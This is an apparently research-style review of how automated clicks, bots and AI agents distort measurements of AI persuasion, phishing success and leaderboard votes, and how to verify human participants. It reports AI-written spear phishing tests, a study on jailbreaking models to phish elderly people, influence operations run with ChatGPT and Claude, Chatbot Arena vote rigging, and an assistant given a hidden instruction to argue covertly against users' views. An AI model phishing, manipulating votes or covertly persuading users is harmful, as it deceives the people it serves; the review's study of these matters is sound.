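Mail software sometimes opens these links too. According to *What You See is Not What You Get* (2023), some email services, including Gmail and Apple Mail, pass messages through intermediate servers, which can register a click that the recipient never made. Security scanners also follow links to look for malicious pages. The study treated a click as probably automatic if it came from the mail provider's network or a hosting company instead of the recipient's local network. This rule can also exclude clicks by real people, such as those whose employer routes their traffic through a data centre.

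An older method relies on the user-agent string, a label that a program sends to identify itself to a website. *Emerging Phishing Trends and Effectiveness of the Anti-Phishing Landing Page* (2014) used it to find 2,110 internet addresses belonging to crawlers among the visitors to a page that warns people about phishing. But the label is easy to fake, and people who run security scanners have a good reason to fake it, because attackers who recognized a scanner could show it a harmless page.

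*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of AI-written phishing, describes no filter for automatic clicks. The study randomly assigned 101 volunteers, mostly from universities, to four kinds of email. The click rates were 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails personalised by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 56% for AI-personalised emails that people could correct.

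Because people were assigned to groups at random, scanners that open links regardless of an email's wording would have opened roughly the same share in every group. The spam group had only 3 clicks from 26 people. If scanners made all three, they opened about 12% of links, and people in the AI group must have opened about 48% of the rest to bring its total to 54%. Three clicks are too few for a precise estimate, and the scanners' rate could have been as high as 29%. Even then, people would have opened about 35% of the remaining links, so scanners probably don't explain the AI's success.

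The comparison with human experts is less reliable. The experts wrote one email for all 24 recipients in their group, and in 11 copies a formatting error made the last 25 words part of the link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13. The error may have inflated the experts' click rate, though with groups this small the difference could be due to chance.

Heiding and colleagues suggest that the true click rates may be higher than they measured, because only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity and the others may not have read their email. But they counted a click as activity, so a scanner's click could have made a participant who hadn't read their email look active.

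Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university. They had the university's spam filter accept everything from their server, which may also have reduced automatic link checks. This setting would not have stopped a scanner in someone's mail app, and the main text describes no rule for removing automatic clicks. The landing page invited everyone who clicked to fill in a survey, but 498 clicks produced only 19 complete responses, too few to confirm that people made the other clicks.

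The study reports that personalised AI emails had a click rate of 10.0%, almost three times the rate for generic emails. (The 10.0% is a share of emails sent. As a share of emails delivered, which the study uses for its other rates, it is 10.4%.) However, the personalised emails went only to people with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. The click rates for each group allow a fairer comparison:

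| Public information about the recipient | Personalised AI email | Generic AI email | Generic human-written email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among people about whom public information was available, personalised AI emails were clicked about one and a half times as often as generic AI emails and about twice as often as generic human-written ones. These ratios are imprecise because the click rate for each kind of generic email comes from only about 100 people. If automated scanners clicked links equally often in every kind of email, they would have raised all the rates and made the ratios smaller than those for human clicks alone.

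A security researcher also personalised 100 emails by hand, spending about seven minutes on each, and recipients clicked on 24 of the 99 that arrived. The AI's emails did much worse in this test, although they came from small models that the team ran on its own computers. In another test, AI-written emails compromised 11% of 108 senior volunteers (Heiding and Lermen, 2025, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*).

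Even a real click is of little use to an attacker unless it leads to something further, such as a payment. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the 101-person study, estimates phishing profits by assuming that 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to a payment. These figures come from ordinary marketing because the phishing literature has no credible ones.

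Researchers can get closer to measuring actual harm, and exclude most scanners, by counting people who enter a password on the linked page. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that an organisation sent to its employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees clicked on 12.47% of them, but submitted login details in only 2.99% of the cases where the test asked for them. The gap doesn't show how many clicks were automatic, since many people presumably became suspicious when they saw the page.

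### Influence operations that applaud themselves

People who run covert influence operations often inflate counts on purpose, unlike mail scanners, which do it by accident. They publish a post from one fake account and use others to like it, share it and reply. An investigator needs to know how much of the reaction came from outside the operation.

AI companies have an unusual source of evidence, because they can see what an operation asked their models to write. In June 2025, OpenAI described a campaign, probably of Chinese origin, that used ChatGPT to write critical comments about a Taiwanese video game and then an article claiming that the game had met with widespread backlash. Anyone who counted the comments would have found some support for the article, but OpenAI could trace both to the same users. This method misses likes that an operation buys and replies that it writes with another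 company's model.

OpenAI also grades operations on the Breakout Scale, which its investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 before joining the company. An operation stays in the lowest category if its posts remain in one community on one platform. It rises if the posts spread to other communities, then if mainstream media or celebrities repeat them, and reaches the top if they provoke a policy response or calls for violence. An operation can't easily fake the higher levels with its own accounts. But the scale measures how far a message travelled, so a journalist who repeats a false story to debunk it may raise the grade even if the story persuades nobody.

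Anthropic reported in April 2025 on an influence-for-hire service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts. The service used Claude to write comments and to decide when each account should like, share or reply to real people's posts. According to Anthropic, the operation engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts, though none of its content went viral. That number doesn't measure how many people were persuaded, because an account that likes 10,000 strangers' posts has engaged with 10,000 authentic accounts even if they all ignore it.

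Outside investigators don't have the prompts, so they have to rely on what is publicly visible. In October 2025 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network of more than 50 accounts on X that used AI-generated material to encourage Iranians to revolt. It judged that the network got little genuine engagement, although some posts had tens of thousands of views. The network had shared those posts in large public communities on X and may have paid to promote them, so the views are weak evidence that people found the posts convincing.

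### AI-written posts on LinkedIn

Ordinary users can also gain from automated reactions. Wu and colleagues, whose estimate of how much LinkedIn text is AI-written was cited earlier, mainly studied whether such text attracts more engagement. They gave each post an AI score from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated) and compared posts by the same author, which prevents popular authors from distorting the result.

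Posts that scored 0.1 higher had 1.5% more reactions and 1.9% more comments. For the median post, which had 66 reactions and 5 comments, these small differences amount to about one more reaction and 0.1 more comments.

One automated comment for every nine posts would therefore be enough to produce the whole difference in comments, but only if the automated comments went disproportionately to an author's more AI-like posts. Software that comments equally on everything an author writes would not create a difference between those posts.

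Posts with high AI scores could attract more automated comments for several reasons. An author might start using a service that both drafts posts and arranges automated comments on them. Commenting software might also pick out long posts, which tend to have higher AI scores, or use a language model to choose posts. Laurito and colleagues found that language models prefer AI-written text, at least in product descriptions.

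Wu and colleagues don't mention automated commenting among their limitations. They do warn that the study can't establish cause and effect because, for example, authors who care more about going viral might use AI to improve their chances. These authors might also be more likely to pay for automated comments.

Some of the study's other results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Authors whose AI scores rose over time gained 7.9% more comments per post and 5.4% more reactions, and also posted more often. Among authors with similar numbers of followers, a 0.1 higher average score was associated with about 13% more comments but nearly 4% fewer reactions. Automated comments could cause the combination of more comments and fewer reactions, but software can add likes just as easily, and heavy AI users may write posts that invite discussion.

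Most of the engagement has a simpler explanation. In the study, an author's more AI-like posts were longer, contained fewer links and more often asked readers to comment, share or follow. Features like these accounted for 92% of the association between AI-like writing and total engagement, and 72% of its association with comments. Posts that asked for comments, for example by promising to send something to anyone who replied with a certain word, got about 60% more comments than the same author's other posts.

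This makes automated commenting less necessary as an explanation but doesn't rule it out, because software may respond to the same features as people do. If a post offers a free guide to anyone who comments "TRUST", a program can find the post and comment as easily as a person can.

The analysis used only counts of reactions and comments, which can't distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could collect the individual comments and check whether the same few accounts keep replying to an author within seconds. They could then repeat the comparison without those accounts. If the advantage in comments disappeared, automation would be the likely cause. If it remained, that would be much better evidence that people respond to AI-written posts.

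### Votes on model leaderboards

AI companies have a direct commercial interest in the anonymous votes that Chatbot Arena, a public website, uses to rank models. The site sends a visitor's question to two unnamed models, asks the visitor which answer is better, and reveals the models' names after the vote. Each vote is meant to record a person's preference, but automated programs can vote too.

The site uses the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a rating *R* so that the ratings predict the results as well as possible. On the scale that the leaderboard uses, the predicted chance that visitors prefer model A to model B is

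1 / (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400)).

A model rated 5 points above its rival should win about 50.7% of the votes between them. Suppose a model has won exactly half of 10,000 votes against opponents of the same average strength. Adding about 146 wins would raise its share to 50.7% and its rating by about 5 points, which can be enough to overtake a close competitor.

With 129 models paired evenly, any one of them appears in about one comparison in 65, so an attacker who votes only when the favoured model appears would need roughly 9,400 comparisons to cast 146 votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a faster method, in which the attacker can use every comparison. Because Chatbot Arena calculates all the ratings together, a vote between two other models can help the favoured one, for instance by lowering the rating of the model just above it. In simulations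 based on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

The attacker also has to identify which models wrote the anonymous answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that an attacker can do this with more than 95% accuracy, and estimated that about a thousand votes could significantly change a model's position. Its simulated attacker votes only after recognising the target, which partly explains why it needs more votes.

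Both teams used simulations to avoid corrupting the real leaderboard. The results show that the ranking was vulnerable, but not whether anyone has rigged it or how many rigged votes the site would have caught.

The second team worked with the site's developers to improve its defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often a user could vote and checks for suspicious users. The developers began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for automated visitors. The first team tried several defences of its own and concluded that the site needed stronger defences.

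Tests for bots offer little protection against a company that asks its employees or paid strangers to vote for its model, because these voters are human even though their votes don't reflect their preferences. Voting records are more useful because they can expose dishonest people as well as programs. If visitors normally prefer a model half the time, an honest voter has about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing it 20 times in a row. An attacker can avoid this check by casting one vote from each of a thousand accounts, so requiring a login helps most when accounts are hard to obtain.

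## Ways to establish that a counterpart is human

An evaluator who wants human counterparts may need to show that a distinct person owns each account, that this person is present during the study, or that this person composes the replies. Proof of one doesn't establish the others. For example, a participant can pass an identity check, open the study and leave an AI agent to finish it. Another can read out a chatbot's answers throughout a video call.

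The proof needed depends on the counterpart's role. Each audience vote should come from a different person, because votes mean little if one person can cast a thousand of them. Targets of persuasion have to be present to see the argument. People who serve as a human comparison for the AI have to write their own text.

### Proof that a distinct person exists

Many services ask new users for a selfie and a photo of an identity document, and then check that the faces match. CloudResearch requires this before anyone can take surveys on its Connect platform, and tells customers that AI agents can't complete the step. But an agent's owner can complete it with a genuine document and then let the agent use the account. The company accepts that people could also get in with stolen identities or compromised accounts, though it considers these hard to obtain in large numbers.

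Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warned in *Personhood credentials* that AI systems were getting better at producing images and avatars that pass identity checks, and that fraudsters could buy photos of real people holding up their passports. Document checks also collect a name and a face, although the evaluator only needs to know that the participant is a person, and this may put people off a study about a sensitive subject. Some people can't take part at all. The World Bank finds that ID systems in at least 132 countries support some form of digital verification, but around 635 million people live in countries that lack it.

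Researchers can choose whom to invite instead of checking people who sign up. They can draw postal addresses at random or pick names from the voter file (the official list of registered voters). As with random selection from a large panel, an attacker would have to control a great many addresses to get more than a few fake participants into one study.

The Pew Research Center recruits its own panel by post, so it regards faked answers as a threat to opt-in surveys but not to its own. That view is reasonable for invented respondents, but a real person who receives a letter can still ask a chatbot for answers. Postal recruitment misses people without a fixed address, and the voter file misses anyone who hasn't registered. Recruiting by post also changes the population under study, since a random sample of households may respond to arguments quite differently from the members of a political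 forum.

A long account history is cheaper evidence, but researchers usually depend on the panel to tell them about it. Westwood wants panels to disclose:

- how they re-verify participants over time, and how often;
- how many surveys they allow each person per day or week;
- how many surveys each participant has completed in the last 1, 7 and 30 days;
- how many quality checks the participant has passed and failed, and whether anyone has reported them for using AI;
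- whether the participant is in the region where they registered, and whether they are using a VPN, which can hide their location.

He would treat any panel that refuses as high-risk. He also prefers panels that host the whole survey themselves, because a panel can't watch how participants behave on another company's survey page.

In *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025), the panel company Verasight replied to his list point by point. Its participants need an American mobile number from a paid carrier, and it compares their details with public records such as the voter file. It also checks their location and limits how many surveys they take. But Verasight doesn't say what the limit is, how often it repeats the checks or how many people fail them, so a researcher can't judge from the reply how well these defences work.

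### Personhood credentials and iris scans

A personhood credential is a digital certificate showing that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. A government, for example, could offer one to everybody with a tax number. Enrolment depends on something the person has done offline, such as appearing in person or collecting a passport, and the credential is then stored on their phone.

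When a website requests proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the holder has a valid credential and has not yet used it on that site, without revealing anything else. The site receives a pseudonym that works only there. It can recognise the same holder later and ban them if necessary, but neither the site nor the issuer can link the holder's accounts on different sites. Adler and colleagues based the idea on the fact that AI systems couldn't pass for a person offline or break strong cryptography.

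These credentials are useful for counting an audience because the number each person can hold is limited. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that none becomes too powerful, with each giving a person at most one credential. If a forum accepts four issuers and allows one account per credential, 1,000 verified accounts belong to at least 250 people, whereas without the limit they could all belong to one person.

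Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still hand their one verified account to an AI. They expect that "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them on to software, would appear if a site let people open unlimited accounts with one credential. Expiry dates and regular re-authentication make this harder. They also want credentials to let an AI agent prove that it acts for a real person. A credential used this way shows that there is a real person behind the account, even though software may write every word.

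The best-known scheme of this kind is World ID. Its developer, World, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded, scans people's irises with a ball-shaped camera called an Orb. About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That is about 0.2% of the world's population, so a forum that required World ID would probably lose nearly all its members. Counts of World's app users are higher but less relevant because they include unverified people. In February, Biometric Update put app users at nearly 40 million and verified humans at just over 17 million.

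Regulation also limits World ID's reach. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it* lists Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea among the places that have banned World or taken regulatory action against it.

In October 2026 World made a separate World ID app available in more than 150 countries. The app handles three proofs, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). "Proof of Human" still requires an Orb and is meant to show that the holder is a unique person. "Proof of Presence" needs only a quick check on a phone, and "Proof of Attributes" confirms facts such as age or nationality from a government document. A study that describes its participants as "verified with World ID" should therefore specify which proof they gave.

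World also lets verified people delegate their identity to AI agents through AgentKit, a toolkit it launched in March 2026 (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes the company's banking product, which also combines checks for a live person with verification of agents. These products are sensible for shops and banks that want to know who is responsible for a purchase, but they don't help an evaluator who needs to know whether a person read an argument.

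World attracted many of its users by offering cryptocurrency for a scan. It is now winding down those rewards and moving to paid verification, according to The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents*. Researchers who want to use it may therefore have to pay. Work on a shared format for such proofs is at an early stage. *Verified Human Root* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a standard way to record that somebody has verified a person. The document is a draft that expires in February 2027, and it deliberately does not specify how to do the biometric check.

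### Proof that a person is present

Westwood warns that an identity check at the start of a survey doesn't show who finishes it. The same is true of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated visitors. Rilla and colleagues note that AI agents can hand control back to a person when they meet such a barrier and resume once the person has cleared it.

Evaluators could repeat the check during the study at times that participants can't predict. Suppose someone leaves an agent to complete 80% of a session and can't get back in time to respond to a check. One check at a random moment has an 80% chance of catching them, and two independent checks have a 96% chance. More checks catch more absences, but they interrupt honest participants and remind them that the evaluators suspect automation.

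Live supervision avoids these gaps. Rilla and colleagues consider video sessions with spoken answers the highest level of verification available online. However, supervising 1,000 people individually for 20 minutes each would take one researcher 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Participants also need a camera and somewhere private to talk. A convincing real-time avatar could still get through, and Adler and colleagues cite a case in which a video call failed to prevent AI-powered deception. Where that risk matters, the evaluator can bring people into a laboratory, but this limits the study to those who live nearby.

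Supervision may also change the effect the evaluator wants to measure. People who know a researcher is watching may be embarrassed to change their minds, or may change them to be agreeable. A supervised session is good evidence that a person was persuaded, but weaker evidence that the same person would have been persuaded alone at home.

A cheaper option is a locked-down browser, which takes over the screen and stops the participant from opening other programs, as in some online exams. Westwood thinks this is probably unworkable for surveys, because so many people take them on phones, where such software is impractical. On a laptop, it wouldn't stop someone from consulting a chatbot on a phone beside them. Some people will also reasonably refuse to let software take control of their computer in exchange for a small payment.

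### Proof that a person composed the reply

Typing records can provide evidence of how a reply was produced. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* found that about 9% of participants submitted apparently outsourced text. In its simulations, failing to detect that much outsourcing could shrink measured effects by 10% and increase the required sample size by up to 30%.

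WU Vienna's *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, written for researchers at its own laboratory, recommends recording whether text was typed or pasted without storing sensitive text. It also suggests looking for mouse pointers that jump straight to their target and for browser windows of 1280 by 960 pixels, a size that agents seem to use. These clues are very easy to collect, but a developer could change an agent's window size in a few seconds.

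A typing record can't show who composed the text, since a participant can retype a chatbot's answer from another screen, and agents like Westwood's can imitate human typing. Pasting isn't proof of AI use either, since some people dictate their answers or draft them in another program. Blocking pasting may exclude people who rely on such tools because of a disability.

A time limit can make outside help less practical. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs 30 seconds to type a 20-word reply. Retyping a 50-word message into a chatbot on their phone first would take another 75 seconds. A 45-second limit would leave enough time to reply but not to retype the message, although a participant could photograph it instead. The limit would also cut off slow typists and people working in a second language, while an agent could easily meet it. Time limits are therefore more useful against people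 who get help than against software working alone, and evaluators need to combine them with some check that a person is present.

None of this works well for belief ratings, which are just a click or a slider movement. The evaluator could ask participants to explain each rating aloud, but having to justify an opinion may change it. The study needs human comparators for their text, so the best option is probably to have them write in a supervised room on a computer without internet access.

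### Why trick questions age quickly

Researchers often try to avoid the cost of these checks by adding a question that is easy for people and hard for software. Such questions can work for a while. In 2024, the psychologists Rodriguez and Oppenheimer proposed a set of tests to distinguish people from language models, but by November 2025, according to Rilla and colleagues, current models could solve them.

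WU Vienna recommends having participants enter numbers that appear in a video. Westwood's agent watches videos by taking a still image every three seconds. If four digits appear for one second each, the stills will capture only one or two of them, and the agent will fail. But its developer could have it take two stills per second, and the test would stop working. Other researchers can't use a test unless they know about it, but publishing it gives fraudsters an advantage because they can adapt their agents to beat it.

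Harder questions would catch more agents but also wrongly exclude more people. Westwood warns that they may filter out people who are less educated, less engaged or not native speakers. Losing these people can change a persuasion result even when no agents are present. Suppose half of the participants are graduates, whom the AI's argument moves by 4 points, and half are non-graduates, whom it moves by 12, for an average of 8. If a trick question removes 10% of the graduates and 30% of the non-graduates, graduates make up 56% of those who remain and the average falls to 7.5.

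Hidden instructions have a similar problem, because screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, may read them out too. Rilla and colleagues add that agents are getting better at recognising and ignoring such instructions.

### The same experiment in two samples

Since no check is perfect, an evaluator may do better to measure how much the result depends on checking, for example by running the same experiment in a verified sample and an open one. The verified sample doesn't have to be entirely human, but it should contain far fewer automated accounts than the open one.

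Suppose an AI argues for a congestion charge, and participants rate their support from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The evaluator recruits 4,000 people through an open link and 1,000 whose identity and presence have been checked. In each sample, half talk to the AI about the charge and half talk to it about something unrelated. If individual changes in rating have a standard deviation of 20 points, the results might look like this:

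| Sample | Participants per group | Effect of the argument | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2,000 | 12 points | 10.8 to 13.2 |
| Verified | 500 | 8 points | 5.5 to 10.5 |
| Difference | | 4 points | 1.2 to 6.8 |

The interval for the difference excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Automated accounts are a possible one. If 8 points is the true effect on people, a share *c* of the open sample is automated and those accounts move by *B* points, then

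4 = *c* × (*B* − 8).

The automated accounts would have to move by 28 points if they made up 20% of the open sample, by 48 points if they made up 10%, and by 88 points if they made up 5%. A move of 88 points would require nearly all of them to jump from one end of the scale to the other. If the evaluator has good reason to believe that no more than 5% of the open sample is automated, most of the gap probably comes from something other than automated accounts.

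The most likely alternative explanation is that the two samples contain different kinds of people. Those who agree to verification may be more patient, for example, or less worried about privacy. The evaluator can adjust for age, education and starting opinion, but it is better to recruit everyone the same way and randomly choose who must be verified. Some people will still leave when asked for proof, but the evaluator can at least see how many leave and how they answered the opening questions.

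Even this design may miss a small amount of contamination. If 5% of the open sample were automated and moved by 28 points, the gap would be 1 point, too small to distinguish from chance in this design. Yes/no questions need far larger samples. For example, support might be 30% in both samples without the argument, and rise to 42% in the open sample and 38% in the verified sample with it. The evaluator would then need about 4,400 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point gap.

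Verifying the participants in every experiment would be expensive. *Synthetic respondents and the illusion of human data* recommends a clearer distinction between exploratory work in convenience samples and confirmatory work in samples with high assurance that participants are human. An evaluator could try twenty versions of a persuasive prompt in an open panel, then test only the best two on verified people. This saves money, but the open panel may favor prompts that work mainly on automated accounts and screen out some that work well on people.

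### Calibration with a supervised subsample

If a full verified sample costs too much, the evaluator can supervise a small random subsample of the open sample. Zhang and colleagues calibrated their tests similarly, on people who took the survey in person. A subsample from the study itself has the further advantage of resembling the other participants.

The sample of supervised people has to be fairly large to be useful. If a detector flags 5 of 200 supervised people, or 2.5%, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%. If it also flags 6% of the open sample and catches every agent, the true share of agents could be between 0.3% and 5.2%, even before allowing for chance variation in the 6%.

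Evaluators can also invite participants to a supervised session, since nobody will attend for an account with no person behind it. If they invite 200 accounts at random and people attend for 190 of them, at most 5% of the invited accounts have no person behind them. This limit doesn't depend on a detector. If people attend for only 150, the limit rises to 25%, though most of the absentees may simply be busy. Paying generously for attendance may therefore be a better investment than another detection tool. The limit doesn't include people who attend but used an agent for the survey.

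### Recontact after several months

Persuasion researchers often contact participants again to see whether a change of opinion has lasted. This follow-up can also reveal accounts that people created for quick money and then abandoned. The evaluator can repeat a few factual questions, such as what year the participant was born, and ask the panel provider which accounts it has since closed for fraud.

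Consistent answers over several months don't prove that an account belongs to a person, because an operator can store the account's earlier answers, but requiring them does make fraud harder. Many real people also don't return for a follow-up, and if the AI's argument affected who came back, comparing only those who did would bias the result. The evaluator should report the return rate for each group and treat the follow-up as extra evidence, without excluding everyone who missed it.

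### Limits fixed before the data arrive

The worst-case bounds explained earlier require an upper limit on the share of automated accounts. Evaluators should set this limit before they see the results, because a small change in it can change the conclusion, and a researcher who chose afterwards could easily justify the limit that gave the result they wanted. With an observed effect of 4 points on a yes/no question, the smallest possible effect on people is about +1 point if the limit is 3%, but about −1 point if it is 5%.

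The limit could come from attendance at supervised sessions, a calibrated detector or earlier studies of the same panel. If the evaluator publishes the figures, a reader who finds the limit too low can recalculate the range. The evaluator should also state in advance what would count as success, such as an effect that remains above zero at a limit of 5%.

### What a study should report

*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* calls for a minimum reporting checklist for online studies in vulnerable settings, along with analyses that allow for contamination. Rothschild and colleagues want clear definitions and enough material for others to repeat the work, while WU Vienna asks its researchers to document every exclusion rule and have people review automated flags. Combined with the advice of Westwood and of Rilla and colleagues, and adapted to tests of AI influence,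 these recommendations suggest that a study should report:

- the exact effect it estimates, and whether the population includes people using their usual AI tools;
- how and when it recruited participants, and what the panel disclosed about the five points on Westwood's list;
- which checks it used for existence, presence and composition, and when in the study each took place;
- what it told participants about AI use and detection, in the original wording;
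- how many people each check excluded, separately for each treatment group;
- who built and paid for each detector, which version and threshold it used, and its error rates on known people and named agents;
- whether its figures refer to AI-assisted people, agents that complete a single survey or agents that hold lasting accounts;
- which exclusion rules it set in advance, and how many automated flags human reviewers overturned;
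- the main result with and without flagged participants, and the range of possible effects at the limit it fixed beforehand;
- the questionnaire, sampling protocol and analysis code, with an independent reviewer holding any details that would help people evade detection.

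## Staged conversations compared with months of ordinary use

Most of these checks are far easier to apply when the evaluator stages the conversation and chooses the participants, subject and interface. But people at home rarely spend fifteen minutes letting a chatbot argue with them about a policy they oppose. An evaluator who uses controlled samples to reduce contamination may therefore lose more in realism than they gain in cleaner data. Two large experiments from 2026, one staged and one spread over weeks of everyday use, help to assess this trade-off.

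### Fourteen minutes with a persuader

The staged study, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), comes from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It covers 18,978 live text conversations with 6,923 people recruited through Prolific. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The platform then randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants then rated the proposal again.

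| Human comparators | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The selected laypeople came from the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm. All three groups competed for a top prize of £1,000.

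The AI's lead seems to come from the volume of its arguments. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. The researchers used the AI to coach 43 of the debaters it had beaten, but those debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words per message and made it wait about 90 seconds before replying, it did no better than the coached debaters.

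In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat. Talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence, although the canvassers' firm had collected money for the charity for seven years.

People don't always act on advice they find convincing, though. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found that participants judged an AI's advice about a donation more convincing than a person's, but neither kind of advice changed their donation decisions compared with no advice. An adviser has a different job from a fundraiser, which may explain much of the contrast.

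The effects on attitudes also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A similar follow-up found no lasting effect on donations.

### What the interface kept out

Persuaders competing for £1,000 had good reason to ask a chatbot for help, so the researchers blocked copying and pasting for everyone and prevented human persuaders from typing until their partner had replied. The debaters took an average of 95 seconds to send their 54 words. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs 81 seconds for that, which leaves little time to consult a phone.

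A persuader could still have retyped a chatbot's words, but the slowed-down AI shows roughly how much that would have helped. It matched the coached debaters and was 4.2 points less persuasive than the full-speed AI, so the full-speed AI would probably still have won even if every debater had cheated this way. Few of them seem to have done so, since after coaching they made four or five checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed-down AI.

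The study did less to check its targets. Live matching required them to take part at the same time as a partner, and the platform ended any conversation after four minutes of silence. A browser agent can meet both conditions. GPT-4 screened participants for engagement, but a language model can easily write engaged answers, so the screening probably removed more bored people than agents. Blocking paste stops an agent that pastes its text, such as Perplexity's, but not one that types. The methods section describes no test for automated participants. Participants could also return for further sessions, so one automated account might have contributed several conversations.

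These gaps hardly affect the main comparison. Suppose 5% of the targets were automated, and the human targets found the AI and the debaters equally persuasive. To produce the AI's 4.6-point lead, the automated accounts would have had to move 92 points further after talking to the AI than after talking to a debater. In the donation experiment, 5% of accounts could have produced at most 5 pence of the AI's 14.7-pence lead, even if they gave the whole pound after talking to the AI and nothing after talking to a canvasser.

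### Eight weeks with an everyday assistant

Velez and colleagues tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't come to discuss politics. They built a general-purpose assistant with web search and a phone app, and participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 registered voters to three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to add a sentence or two against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever it fit the conversation. The others kept the ordinary assistant, and 632 of these had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

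Eight weeks of covert arguments moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36.

The gap exists partly because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned a basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen a mention. The researchers then gave everyone an economic news story and suggested questions about money, which helped raise that share to 60%. In ordinary use, fewer people given an assistant with the same instruction would probably have seen it mention a basic income.

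Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect was 0.068 among people who received an argument for the intended side because of the hidden instruction. That is twice the overall effect but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were brief, typically 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Receiving more of them didn't obviously increase persuasion. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for such arguments received more than twice as many as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

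Some participants did notice. The covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and was less willing to keep using it. A company whose assistant argued harder might persuade more users but would also risk losing them.

### Who was at the keyboard

The study offers good evidence that its participants were real people, but much less that they took part themselves. The team e-mailed 4.97 million people from the voter files of California, Florida and South Dakota. Each invitation contained a single-use code, so every account required a separate code.

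This is less reassuring than it sounds because only 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand of those invited. If people who planned to automate the work were more likely to accept, they could have made up a much larger share of participants than of voters. The low response rate also made the sample less representative. Republicans are 31% of registered voters in the three states but were 16% of participants.

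Participants could enter the experiment only if they had recently completed a task or survey and could be reached by e-mail or text message. The methods and appendix mention no bot detection, attention checks or tests for AI-written messages.

Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, and someone could have used a browser agent to hold them. But each account could earn only about $32 over the eight weeks, and an agent would have saved little effort because a person could reach ten conversations by typing a few throwaway questions. Participants averaged about eight conversations a week, so agents that reliably met the target were probably uncommon, though the average doesn't rule out a few.

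Owners of such agents might have answered the surveys honestly without reading any of the chats, so the logs would contain arguments that nobody saw. Agents might also bring up different subjects than people do, which would distort the study's most useful measurement, how often a chance to persuade arises. People who invent questions to reach ten conversations distort that measurement too, and they seem likely to be more common than agents.

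### A tenfold difference in one sample

Other writers had already doubted that staged results would carry over to ordinary life. Simon (2026) argued in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. Tadepalli (2026) went further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concluding that staged results haven't carried over because there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the wild, even though any campaign could use it. Missing evidence is a weak argument on its own, since covert influence is hard to see and nobody can reliably count it. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is a much better test because it compares staged and ordinary settings within one sample.

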